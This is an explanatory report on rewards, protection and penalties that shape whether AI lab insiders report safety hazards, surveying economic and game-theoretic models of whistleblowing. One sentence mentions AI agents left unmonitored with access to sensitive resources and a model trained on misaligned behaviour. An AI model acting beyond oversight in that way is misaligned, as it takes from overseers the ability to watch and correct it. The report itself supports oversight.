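# Reporting Incentives for Insiders in AI Labs: Rewards, Protection and Penalties for Silence

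## What AI lab insiders know and what moves them to report it

Reporting incentives are what a person who knows of wrongdoing or danger at work stands to gain or lose by reporting it or staying silent. Governments have shaped these incentives for decades, most visibly in finance, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people for information about fraud. Since about 2024, people have also discussed reporting incentives at AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of what such a company does. Much of the literature uses the term "whistleblower" for an insider who reports.

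Some lab insiders are worried. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, November 2026) summarised an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. According to the investigation, rank-and-file staff at both companies feared that some internal models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) had described similar unease two and a half years earlier. Few people outside the companies have used the unreleased models, so few can judge whether the fears are sound.

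### Regulator, firm and worker

Here, "the regulator" means any public authority that can receive a report and act on it, such as a state attorney general or the European Union's AI Office. It aims to find hazards early and deter firms from creating them. It learns about hazards from what a firm publishes or files, from its own inspections, and from what people choose to send it.

The firm wants to release competitive models, protect its trade secrets and avoid a sanction. A sanction here is the fine or settlement the firm pays after an authority establishes a violation. The firm knows its own conduct better than any outsider does, but it cannot predict which of its staff will talk. The worker wants pay, a career and the respect of colleagues, and often wants the technology to be safe. The worker knows one part of the firm well, but has to guess whether the regulator would act on a report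 and whether the firm would punish the worker for making it.

Katyal (2018), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that insider reports are especially effective where one side knows much more than the other, as in corporate wrongdoing. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, attribute the wide knowledge gap in AI to the speed of development and to how few outsiders understand the technology or the culture of the firms. They also cite figures from other industries, where whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. These figures are only a loose guide to AI, because fraud leaves accounts that an investigator can check afterwards, while a researcher's judgement that a model is dangerous may leave no comparable record.

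### What an employee may see first

Labs' reporting policies give a fair list of the hazards. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a periodic grading of AI companies, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked labs which concerns their policies cover. The options included breaches of a lab's published safety framework, pressure to suppress safety concerns, and misleading statements to regulators or evaluators about what a model can do.

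Testing is the obvious place for an employee to notice a problem. A team may skip a test, cut it short, or run it on a different version from the one the firm releases. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the tested and released versions, and that its summary document for the model did not mention them. The changes may well have been harmless, but readers of the document had no reason to ask about them.

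A lab's security is even harder to assess from outside. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) noted that it was unclear whether leading developers followed several known practices for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These practices include access controls and the detection of insider threats. An engineer with an ordinary login may know whether their lab follows them for at least one system.

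Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what can happen inside a lab without public knowledge. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several lapses from it, including unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, that bore on the risk of chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. This limits what reporting incentives can achieve, because insiders cannot report a hazard that none of them has recognised.

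Published claims can also differ from practice. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a lab whose routine safety evaluation finds that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the lab adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to bypass, releases the model and misstates the test results in public. The employees who ran the evaluation know all this, but a regulator could not learn it from the public statement.

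Audits and inspections are poorly timed to close the gap. Labs use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). New laws in California and New York require risk reports on this internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for making such reports transparent. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of its model finished only after broad internal use had begun. Staff who work with a model every day during that period can encounter a danger well before an outside tester finishes.

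The testers also work within limits that the firm sets. The labs that answered the survey's question on access said the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks. OpenAI requires testers to get approval before publishing results from the pre-release period, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the final decision on what their own model documentation includes. A reviewer can examine more with the firm's help. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used non-public material when it examined one section of an earlier Anthropic risk report, but Anthropic decided what to share.

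Other hazards are things people do or fail to do. A skipped test leaves no result for an inspector to find, and a manager may pressure an evaluator in a conversation that nobody writes down.

Bommasani and colleagues cite outside evaluators' numbers, diversity and independence from the developer as strengths. An employee with a salary to protect cannot match that independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses having outside evaluators work within the lab. This arrangement remains voluntary, and the evaluators learn non-public facts, so they become insiders who must also decide whether to report.

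### Where a report can go

An internal report goes to a manager, a hotline or the board. It gives the firm a chance to fix the problem quickly and keeps trade secrets inside the company, but the people who receive it may have reasons to suppress it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* observed that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Outsiders have struggled to learn how such channels work. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports lab insiders, asked companies to publish their policies, one replied with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

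A tip is a report of a suspected violation or hazard to a public authority. A public disclosure is made to everyone, through the press or under the insider's own name. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left the company in 2026 and publicly criticised its safety culture in an essay for The Atlantic (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). AIWI has documented 6 cases of named lab insiders and 16 of anonymous ones.

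Whistleblowers often try more than one channel. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries. Half made their first report inside the organisation, while at least 83% made their last one to an outside party. Some people therefore use the channels in sequence, and they tend to report externally when the internal channel is weak.

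### The decision as one inequality

Governments have three main ways to influence what an insider does. A reward is money that a public authority pays for a tip, usually as a share of the resulting sanction. Protection means legal rules that forbid retaliation and compensate its victims. Retaliation is any harm a firm does to a person for reporting, from dismissal to a lawsuit. A penalty for silence punishes someone who knew of a hazard and had a duty to report it but did not.

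A simple model puts all three on one scale. Suppose the insider values everything in money. Reporting brings an expected reward of q·r·F and a moral value M, and it costs ρ·L + K. Silence costs d·s, the chance of discovery times the penalty. The person reports when reporting leaves them better off than silence, which after moving one term across gives:

q·r·F + M + d·s > ρ·L + K

| Term | Meaning | What changes it |
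|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the tip leads to a sanction | The regulator's staff and expertise |
| r | Share of the sanction that goes to the insider | The reward |
| F | Size of the sanction | The law on the underlying violation |
| M | Moral value of reporting, in money | Conscience, and possibly the reward itself |
| d | Chance that someone discovers the silence | Inspections and other people's reports |
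| s | Penalty for silence | A legal duty to report |
| ρ | Chance of retaliation | Protection and anonymity |
| L | Loss from retaliation that nobody compensates | Protection, through back pay and damages |
| K | Other costs, such as stress and lost friendships | Advice and support |

Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant knows that managers have signed off on valve inspections that nobody carried out. In this example, with invented numbers, there is a 10% chance of a sanction, which would likely be $2 million. The engineer would give up $15,000 to see the matter reported. There is a 60% chance of retaliation, which would cost the engineer $120,000, and other costs come to $10,000.

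A 20% reward adds an expected $40,000 to the left side. Protection halves both the chance of retaliation and the uncompensated loss, which cuts ρ·L from $72,000 to $18,000. A $50,000 penalty for silence, with a 20% chance of discovery, adds an expected $10,000 to the left side.

| Instruments in force | Left side | Right side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $82,000 | Silence |
| Reward | $55,000 | $82,000 | Silence |
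| Protection | $15,000 | $28,000 | Silence |
| Penalty for silence | $25,000 | $82,000 | Silence |
| Protection and penalty | $25,000 | $28,000 | Silence |
| Reward and protection | $55,000 | $28,000 | Report |

No single instrument is enough to make this engineer report. The result also depends heavily on q. In its 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, according to agency figures cited by Beri and Baker. That is roughly one award for every 530 tips. Many of those tips were unhelpful and awards can follow years later, so the ratio understates the prospects of a well-documented case. Still, an engineer who used this ratio as q would put the expected reward at about $750 and would stay silent even with all three instruments in force.

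F can also be zero. A lab may break its own safety policy without breaking any law, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and then there is no sanction to share, however generous the reward rule. What an insider stands to gain or lose by reporting the same information also depends on where they report it. An internal report earns no share of a sanction unless the rules provide for one, and Ganz and Koch describe legal protection for public disclosure as unprecedented in the United States.

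There is little evidence on the size of the terms. Of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, at least 87% had an apparent moral motive, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the ranges reflect missing data). These figures don't show that money matters little, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, and the sample includes only people who reported. Where no reward exists, the people who report will mostly be those with a high M, and those whom a reward might have moved will be missing from the sample.

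The same study found three common deterrents: fear of retaliation (43–83% of cases), social costs (47–77%) and doubt that anyone would act (40–83%). These ranges overlap too much to rank the deterrents, although Ganz and Koch call doubt the primary one. Doubt may deter people in two ways, though, because it lowers q and, for someone who cares more about stopping the hazard than about having spoken up, also lowers M.

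The inequality treats a 60% chance of losing $120,000 as equal to a certain loss of $72,000, but most people with a mortgage would find the gamble worse. It also treats M as fixed, though a payment might weaken the moral motive to report, an effect known as crowding out. Beri and Baker note that experiments on this effect conflict.

### Why AI labs are a hard case

Labs pay much of their staff's compensation in equity (shares, options or similar claims on the firm's value), so retaliation can push L far above a lost salary. Confidentiality agreements add the threat of a lawsuit. Bullock and Arnold note that terms like those OpenAI put to departing staff until 2024 can deter people even if the suit would fail. Insiders' knowledge is also so specialised that an authority without its own AI experts may be unable to tell a sound warning from a mistaken one, which lowers q for both.

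## Economic models of rewards, protection and penalties for silence

The inequality above describes an employee who already knows of wrongdoing. Economists usually start earlier, with a firm that is deciding whether to break a rule and knows that an employee may report it. If the prospect of a report makes the violation unprofitable, the firm complies and there is nothing to report, an effect economists call deterrence.

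### The firm's decision

A firm that cares only about money violates when its gain exceeds the expected sanction:

g > p·F

Suppose a firm could gain $50 million (g) by skipping a legally required safety test, and the sanction (F) is $200 million. If inspectors without tips have a 10% chance (p) of catching the firm, the expected sanction (pF) is $20 million, which is less than the gain, so the firm skips the test. If tips raise the chance to 40%, the expected sanction is $80 million and the firm runs the test.

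The break-even chance of detection is 25%. A reward scheme that raised detection from 10% to only 20% would not change this firm's decision, though it would deter firms with gains between $20 million and $40 million. Since p cannot exceed 100%, tips cannot deter a firm whose gain is larger than the sanction, no matter how many are submitted. An AI lab that valued a few months' lead over its competitors at $300 million would skip the test even if it were certain to be caught.

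Authorities also make mistakes and sanction some firms that complied. If a compliant firm faces a chance e of a mistaken sanction, compliance costs it e·F, and the firm violates when:

g > (p − e)·F

| Situation | Chance of sanction if the firm violates (p) | Chance if it complies (e) | Extra expected sanction from violating | Decision with a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | 10% | 0% | $20 million | Violate |
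| Accurate tips | 40% | 0% | $80 million | Comply |
| Tips with many errors | 40% | 20% | $40 million | Violate |

In the last row the authority still catches 40% of violators, but complying no longer reduces the firm's risk of punishment by enough to be worth $50 million. With p at 40%, deterrence fails once e passes 15%. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, derived this condition for workplaces where employees report both guilty and innocent firms. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, found that the same difference between p and e determines whether a bank's customer launders money. An authority that cannot tell good tips from bad ones could receive far more tips without deterring anyone.

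### How large the reward should be

In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, Givati (2016) modelled one employer and one employee. The employer decides whether to break the law, and the employee decides whether to report in return for a reward. Reporting harms the employee personally, for example through ostracism or worse job prospects. The employee can also report an invented violation, with some chance of succeeding. Givati then looked for the reward that is best for society.

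The firm's gain from a violation, relative to the sanction, determines the detection chance the authority needs to deter it. A $50 million gain against a $200 million sanction requires a 25% chance of detection, while a $20 million gain against a $40 million sanction requires 50%. In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) concluded that reports of minor violations may deserve larger rewards than reports of grave ones, because the law often punishes minor violations lightly.

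The reward should also be higher when insiders have more to lose by reporting. Givati gives the example of young start-up employees, who may need a larger reward than car workers close to retirement because they have more future earnings to lose. AI lab staff look much more like the start-up employees. But when insiders would lose a great deal, Givati found that society does better to offer no reward and tolerate the violation, because inducing people to report would harm them too much. That conclusion depends on how much harm the violation does, and it would be hard to defend for a hazard that could kill many people.

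The chance that a true report fails can matter even more than these two factors. Suppose employees' personal costs of reporting are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, inspectors find nothing on their own, and 80% of true tips lead to a sanction. Reaching 25% detection then takes a reward of about $3.9 million. If only 40% of true tips lead to a sanction, the reward must be four times as large, about $15.6 million, because twice as many employees must report and each is half as likely to receive it. An authority that hired enough experts to judge tips well could therefore pay much smaller rewards.

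In Givati's model, the optimal reward rises and then falls as the risk of false reports grows, just as it does with the whistleblower's personal cost. A moderate risk of false reports makes compliance less valuable to the firm, so the authority needs a larger reward to keep the firm compliant. The larger reward works because it encourages true reports more than false ones. Above some level of risk, a reward large enough to deter the firm would also make a false report very likely, so the optimal reward drops to zero.

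In 2017 Givati compared his three factors (the firm's gain, the reporter's cost and the chance of success) with those in the SEC's and the US tax authority's rules for setting individual awards, and found no matches.

### Separating true reports from false ones

Buccirossi and colleagues added a penalty for false reporting. In their basic model, an employee pays the penalty whenever a court rejects the report, and courts sometimes reject true ones. Suppose the reward is $10 million, and courts uphold 80% of true reports and 10% of invented ones. An employee who has seen a violation will report it as long as the penalty is below $40 million. An employee who has seen nothing will invent a report unless the penalty is at least $1.1 million. If the penalty is between these figures, only employees who have seen a violation will report.

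With a less accurate court, the range of workable penalties shrinks quickly. If the court upholds 55% of true reports and 45% of invented ones, the penalty has to be between about $8.2 million and $12.2 million, and every honest reporter faces a 45% chance of a ruinous penalty. If it upholds 50% of both, no penalty works. A stricter standard of proof doesn't solve this, because more true reports would also fail. Greater accuracy was the only change Buccirossi and colleagues found to help in every case, and they advised countries with weak courts not to adopt rewards.

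To attract reports, a reward has to make up for the cost of retaliation. If retaliation would cost the reporter $2 million and 80% of true reports succeed, a reward below $2.5 million attracts nobody, because the expected payment is less than $2 million.

The employee in these models always knows whether the firm broke the law. An AI researcher who suspects that a model is dangerous may be sincere but wrong, and a penalty designed for liars would also discourage that researcher from reporting. Honest error is probably a larger risk in AI than fabrication, so heavy penalties for failed reports are a poor fit.

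### Deals between the firm and the employee

The reward has to stay below the sanction, because a larger reward would invite fraud. With a reward of $250 million and a sanction of $200 million, a firm and its employee could stage a violation, report it and share the remaining $50 million. The SEC's range of 10–30%, which Beri and Baker recommend as a model for AI, keeps the reward well below the sanction.

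The firm could also pay the employee to stay silent, which is easier when the reward is small. Suppose the reward is 30% of a $200 million sanction, and 80% of tips succeed. A tip then costs the firm an expected $160 million and earns the employee an expected $48 million. Any payment between those amounts leaves both better off than a tip would. Buccirossi and colleagues found that the reward generally has to exceed the sanction to prevent such a deal, unless the deal itself is costly to make. If deals cost nothing to make, no reward could prevent both kinds of collusion.

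Paying an employee to stay silent leaves evidence, may itself be a crime, and gives the employee a reason to ask for more. The firm also has to pay everyone who knows about the violation. At $48 million each, three employees cost it $144 million, and paying a fourth would bring the total above the expected sanction. But a bribe need not be cash. Buccirossi and colleagues count a promotion as one, and a generous departure package could serve the same purpose while looking like ordinary pay.

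### Reporters who do not act for money

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, modelled people who report for reasons other than rewards. They compared three psychological theories, in which people report to clear their conscience, to improve social welfare or to impose costs on the firm. In the model, an authority chooses how readily to pursue tips and how severely to punish the violations they reveal. They found that the best policy depends on which theory is right, and that it generally involves neither maximum penalties nor pursuing every complaint, even when pursuit costs nothing.

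The deterrence condition helps explain why motives could matter this much. Someone who reports to clear their conscience gets relief from reporting itself, so the size of the sanction has little influence on them. The authority can then choose its policy based mainly on how the firm will react.

A heavy sanction can discourage reporting by employees who care about social welfare, because they consider the consequences. Suppose the authority doubles the sanction in the earlier example to $400 million, and employees believe the fine would close the firm and put their colleagues out of work. If they stop reporting, detection falls from 40% to 10%. The expected sanction then falls from $80 million to $40 million, which is less than the firm's gain, so the firm is no longer deterred. AI lab staff might also hesitate if they thought a crippling fine would let a less careful competitor take the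 lead.

People who want to hurt the firm are instead more likely to report when sanctions are heavier and the authority is certain to pursue complaints. This includes reports about trivial or doubtful matters, which can raise e along with p. They have less to gain if the authority pursues complaints selectively.

Beri and Baker found that most well-known whistleblowers had a moral motive. Conscience and concern for social welfare would both count as moral, so this finding does not settle which policy to choose.

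### Penalties for silence and defensive reports

A penalty for silence can flood the authority with reports, though it seems to avoid the cost of rewards. Takáts (2011) showed this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* for banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government. In the model, which a 2006 version of the paper sets out at length, a bank can pay to examine a transaction and learn whether it looks suspicious. It then decides whether to file a report, at a further cost. The government knows only whether the bank filed a report, not what the bank saw, and it investigates reported and unreported transactions at different rates. It fines the bank if it uncovers money laundering that the bank did not report, but it does not fine the bank for needless reports.

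Take 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are money laundering, and let the bank's examination be right 90% of the time. The examination flags 180 transactions, half of them correctly. Suppose an examination costs $200, a report costs $100, and the government investigates 82% of reported transactions and 2% of the rest when reports are informative. Takáts's formulas then give these results:

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering cases prosecuted |
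|---|---|---|---|
| None | Examines nothing | 0 | 16 |
| $121,000 to $410,000 | Reports what looks suspicious | 180 | 74 |
| Above $410,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 16 |

A transaction that looks innocent still has a 1.2% chance of being money laundering. If the fine is large enough, the bank would rather spend $100 on a report than take that risk, so the government receives 1,000 reports and learns nothing from them.

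Takáts drew two counterintuitive conclusions. First, fines for silence should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes more intensively, which already makes silence riskier for the bank, so the old fine may be excessive. Second, the government may need to charge banks a fee for each report, because otherwise a fine high enough to make them examine transactions can also make them report everything.

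US data fit the theory reasonably well. Banks' reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines rose steeply. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The government's financial crime unit complained of "defensive filing". But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, and nobody can measure the amount of laundering well.

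Italian evidence is mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspections increased reporting, and not only of the low-quality kind. This is compatible with Takáts's theory if Italian banks had been reporting too little. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues concluded from data for 2009–2012 that Italian bankers probably did over-report. But they also inferred from their model, without observing it directly, that the bankers missed fewer real cases.

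Filing a report takes a bank's compliance officer an hour or two, but it can end an individual employee's career. That risk makes needless reports less likely, so it would take a larger penalty to make an employee report every vague doubt. Protection reduces the risk. A penalty for silence that produces useful reports by itself could therefore produce many defensive ones once a legislature adds strong protection, particularly if staff can report anonymously.

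### How the firm can respond

Firms adapt to rewards, protection and penalties, and their simplest response to rewards is to tell fewer people about problems. The McCombs School of Business's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. When rewards are moderate, the manager tells the worker, who usually fixes the defect, but when rewards are very large, the manager keeps quiet and the defect may remain. Secrecy also makes bribery cheaper because the firm has fewer people to pay. A lab could share dangerous test results with only a few senior staff and justify this as good security.

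Whistleblowing can also affect hiring. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) models an employer who may turn away a productive worker for fear of being reported. This seems less likely at an AI lab that competes for scarce researchers, although a lab could still avoid candidates known for speaking out.

A penalty for silence can also lead to secrecy, but in this case employees may want the secrecy too. In Takáts's model, the bank pays the fine whether or not it examined the transaction, so it can't avoid the fine by not looking. But a penalty that applies only to people who knew of a hazard gives staff a reason to avoid learning about hazards.

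*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Whistleblowing* (Ferrara and Ripepi, 2025) models retaliation as a simple game. The firm gains from retaliating because it discourages future reports, and it loses reputation if the report turns out to be false and the retaliation unjustified. The paper concludes that the firm will hold back when reports are credible, but its payoffs imply the opposite. If every report is true, the firm never suffers the reputational loss, so it always retaliates. To deter retaliation against truthful reporters, legal protection has to carry an expected penalty larger than what the firm gains by discouraging other reports. Even then, the firm can retaliate in ways a court can't easily see, such as delayed promotions or quiet blacklisting.

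Protection may also harm the firm by reducing employees' effort. Ting, a political scientist, modelled a manager who approves or rejects projects on the basis of an employee's work. If the manager is inclined to approve projects, protecting whistleblowers can reduce the employee's effort by more than the extra information is worth. Managers at a lab racing to release models probably are inclined to approve them. But the information is worth more when a bad project could do more harm, so this objection is weaker for more serious hazards.

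The most useful response from firms, for society, is a better internal reporting channel. IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research for policymakers, lists avoiding external reports and fines among firms' reasons for building one. In the model in Iwasaki's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, internal reports first become more common as the reward for external tips grows, then fall to zero. Employees often report internally first because a compliance department will act on weaker evidence than a regulator needs, and because they want to stop the harm early. A large enough external reward gives them a reason to wait and collect proof, and the harm can grow in the meantime.

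Buccirossi and colleagues are more suspicious of internal channels. They argue that the law should not require employees to report internally first, because when top managers are the wrongdoers, they can learn from an internal report that they have someone to buy off. Their disagreement with Iwasaki depends largely on who is at fault. An internal report would have been the quickest remedy for a lapse that managers had overlooked, like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier, but it would do little to stop senior executives from releasing a model they know is unsafe.

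Authorities can influence which kind of channel firms build. Angelucci and Han (2015), in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, studied offences that employees commit against the interests of both their employer and society. If the authority partly forgives firms whose employees confess, the firms have a reason to encourage confessions. This approach would be better suited to a case in which an engineer disabled a safeguard to save time than to a violation the firm had planned.

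### Hazards that break no law

Almost all of these calculations depend on F. When a hazard breaks no law, F is zero, so the expected sanction is zero no matter how many employees report it. Bad publicity could replace the sanction, but only if the information becomes public, and a tip to an authority may stay confidential.

If there is no sanction to share, a government could pay a fixed sum instead. But any payment would exceed a sanction of zero, so the limit that prevents staged reports would fail. A lab and an employee could report supposed hazards that are harmless and split the money. The authority would also need a way to decide which reports deserve payment. In the models, a report is true if the firm broke the law, and without a law there is no agreed test. Takáts's penalty for silence has the same problem, since the government can fine a bank only after establishing that a crime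 took place.

Heyes and Kapur's conscientious reporters would still come forward, because their decision doesn't depend on a sanction. Those who care about social welfare would report only if they thought the authority could act on the information.

Legislators can restore F without outlawing the hazard. If a lab must publish accurate test results, misstating them is a violation even when releasing the model is lawful, and an employee who reports the misstatement can earn a share of the fine. But the fine would be for the false statement and could easily be smaller than the gain from releasing the model, in which case even certain detection would not deter the lab.

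## Evolutionary games between regulator, firm and workers

The economic models above mostly treat the regulator's diligence as fixed. But a real regulator has a limited budget and may cut inspections once firms behave well or employees do the monitoring for it. One way to study this is evolutionary game theory, which models large groups whose members copy whatever has recently worked for others, so regulators, firms and workers keep adjusting to one another.

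### How a strategy spreads

Suppose a share x of firms comply with a safety rule and the rest violate it. The replicator equation gives the speed at which that share changes:

dx/dt = x · (payoff from complying − average payoff)

Compliance spreads when it pays more than the average and shrinks when it pays less. With only two strategies, the same equation can be written as:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) · (payoff from complying − payoff from violating)

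If 20% of firms comply and earn 5 while the others earn 3, the average payoff is 3.4. Compliant firms earn 1.6 more than the average, so compliance grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32. The second form gives the same answer (0.2 × 0.8 × 2).

The factor x(1 − x) is tiny when nearly all firms behave alike, because few firms set a different example to copy. If complying always pays the same amount more than violating, getting from 1% compliance to 50% takes about 3.3 times as long as getting there from 20%. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), a model of ethics in the drug industry, found that an industry that has nearly abandoned compliance needs a somewhat larger incentive to restore it in a given time than it would have needed to maintain it. The paper suggests that AI regulation may work the same way, which would be a reason to set incentives before non-compliance spreads.

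### Cycles of inspection and violation

The simplest game has only a regulator and firms. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $1 million, and catching a violator is worth $4 million to it. Inspecting pays only if more than 25% of firms violate. The firm in the earlier example, which stands to gain $50 million from violating and faces a $200 million sanction if caught, violates if its chance of inspection is below 25%. The game is in equilibrium when 25% of firms violate and the regulator inspects 25% of all firms.

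If a legislature doubles the sanction, the equilibrium inspection rate falls to 12.5%, but 25% of firms still violate because the regulator's costs and benefits haven't changed. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examined this paradox, that higher penalties don't reduce violations, in populations that learn by imitation. In very large populations, inspection and crime rise and fall in steady cycles. In simulations of smaller ones, the paradox disappeared. So whether penalties fail to reduce violations depends on how people learn and how many people there are.

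### Adding workers who can report

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Managing Safety in Small Enterprises*, added workers to this game. The government either inspects or does not, firms produce safely or unsafely, and workers report unsafe production or stay silent. The model tracks the inspection rate α, the share of safe firms β and the share of workers who report γ. Its starting values are in arbitrary units:

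| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | Cost of an inspection | 5 |
| g2 | Award to a safe firm that the government inspects | 1 |
| g3 | Fine when an inspection finds unsafe production | 3 |
| g4 | Reward to a worker who reports, if the government inspects | 1 |
| g5 | Fine after a report, if the government does not inspect | 4 |
| g6 | Government's loss from unsafe production that an inspection or report limits | 3 |
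| g7 | Government's loss from unsafe production that nothing limits | 7 |
| n1 | Firm's cost of producing safely | 6 |
| n2 | Firm's loss from accidents if it is unsafe | 4 |
| m1 | Worker's benefit from a safe firm | 3 |
| m2 | Worker's cost of retaliation | 2 |
| m3 | Worker's gain in safety from reporting | 1 |
| m4 | Worker's loss from silence at an unsafe firm | 4 |

With like terms collected, the three equations are:

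dα/dt = α(1 − α) · [(1 − β)γ(g3 − g1 − g4 − g5) + (1 − β)(1 − γ)(g3 + g7 − g1 − g6) − β(g1 + g2)]

dβ/dt = β(1 − β) · [n2 + α(g2 + g3) + (1 − α)γ·g5 − n1]

dγ/dt = γ(1 − γ) · [(1 − β)(m3 + m4 + α·g4 − m2) − β·m1]

Each bracket is the advantage of one strategy over its alternative. The government loses 6 by inspecting a safe firm. It gains 2 by inspecting an unsafe firm if the workers are silent, but loses 7 if they report, because the report would have led to a fine without the inspection. Reports therefore replace inspections in this model. Producing safely costs a firm 6 and avoids 4 in accident losses, so fines and awards have to make up the remaining 2. Constant inspection would add 4 to the advantage of producing safely, and so would universal reporting without inspections.

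With fixed fines and rewards, the simulated shares of safe firms and reporting workers kept fluctuating. When most firms are unsafe, more workers report, and firms respond by becoming safer. Fewer workers then report, and firms cut their safety spending again. Without inspections, the equations have an equilibrium where half of firms are safe and half of workers report, but the shares don't settle there. The paper prints 60% instead of half for the share of safe firms at this equilibrium.

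Wang and colleagues then tried to stop the cycles. They first made the fines shrink as more firms became safe, multiplying each fine by 1 − β. The simulation settled with no inspections, half of firms safe and all workers reporting. Next they made the rewards vary too and tied the fines partly to the inspection rate. This version settled with almost no inspections, all firms safe and all workers silent. Wang and colleagues call this outcome optimal.

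### Problems in the equations

The paper's payoff table conflicts with its equations in two places. In the table, an unsafe firm that escapes inspection pays the fine g5 when its workers stay silent and nothing when they report. The equation and the paper's text both reverse this, so the table is probably a misprint.

The other conflict matters much more. In the table, a worker at a safe firm receives m1 whether or not they are willing to report, so m1 should cancel. Yet the equation subtracts β·m1 from the advantage of reporting. Only this term makes workers fall silent as firms become safe, and the paper's proof that silence is stable depends on it.

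Without the term, the bracket for workers is (1 − β)(m3 + m4 + α·g4 − m2), which is never negative at the paper's values, so willingness to report never declines. Under the original fixed fines, the cycles then disappear, inspections fall to zero and every firm ends up safe. The shrinking fine would be worse, because it would leave only half of firms safe.

In the "optimal" outcome, there are no inspections and workers stay silent, so an unsafe firm saves 6 and loses 4. By the paper's own equation, unsafe production would then spread again. The second scheme's additional rewards can't prevent this, because each is multiplied by the inspection rate. When that rate is zero, the scheme is identical to the first.

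### A worker with more to lose

In the corrected model, workers at an unsafe firm gain from reporting when:

m3 + m4 + α·g4 > m2

With the paper's values, the left side is at least 5 and the right side is 2, so workers report without any reward, mainly because silence endangers them (m4). That assumption is reasonable for someone who works beside a faulty press, but a researcher at an AI lab is usually in no more danger from an unsafe model than anyone else, and may have valuable equity to lose by reporting.

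Suppose, purely for illustration, that m4 is 0 and m2 is 10, with everything else unchanged. The condition becomes 1 + α·g4 > 10, so the reward has to exceed 9/α:

| Inspection rate (α) | Reward needed (g4) |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 9 |
| 0.5 | More than 18 |
| 0.1 | More than 90 |
| 0 | No reward is enough |

The required reward depends on the inspection rate because workers in the model receive it only when the government inspects. If the government paid for every confirmed report, a reward above 9 would be enough. But even that is more than twice the largest fine in the model, so it would encourage staged violations. A reward of 18 would also discourage the inspections it depends on, because inspecting an unsafe firm whose workers report would leave the government 24 worse off than not inspecting.

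With the original reward of 1, these workers all stop reporting. The model then reduces to a game between government and firms, which cycles around an inspection rate of 50% with 25% of firms safe. The shrinking fine stops the cycles, but the government inspects more, about 58% of the time, and fewer firms are safe, about 19%. With the paper's original workers, the same fine kept half of firms safe without any inspections. The good results therefore depended on workers having a strong personal reason to report, which lab employees may lack.

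Even in small enterprises, workers may be less willing to report than the 2018 values imply. *Agent-Based Modeling of Employee Protection-Oriented Safety Proactivity Behaviors at Small Scale Enterprises* (Wang, Curcuruto and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews at 105 high-risk small Chinese enterprises, where most employees who faced safety risks stayed silent.

### Penalties and rewards for firms

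*Dynamic reward-penalty incentives and occupational health governance* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) models a local regulator and polluting firms, but not workers. A firm either invests in its workers' health or neglects it. The regulator supervises strictly or loosely. Under strict supervision, it pays a reward to firms that invest and fines those it catches neglecting workers' health. Because the rewards go to firms, the results have little bearing on paying employees for tips.

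Fixed rewards and fines again produced endless cycles. The system stabilized when the fine shrank as more firms invested, whether the reward was fixed or grew with the share of firms investing. Li and colleagues concluded that adjusting both the reward and the fine gives the highest lasting level of protection.

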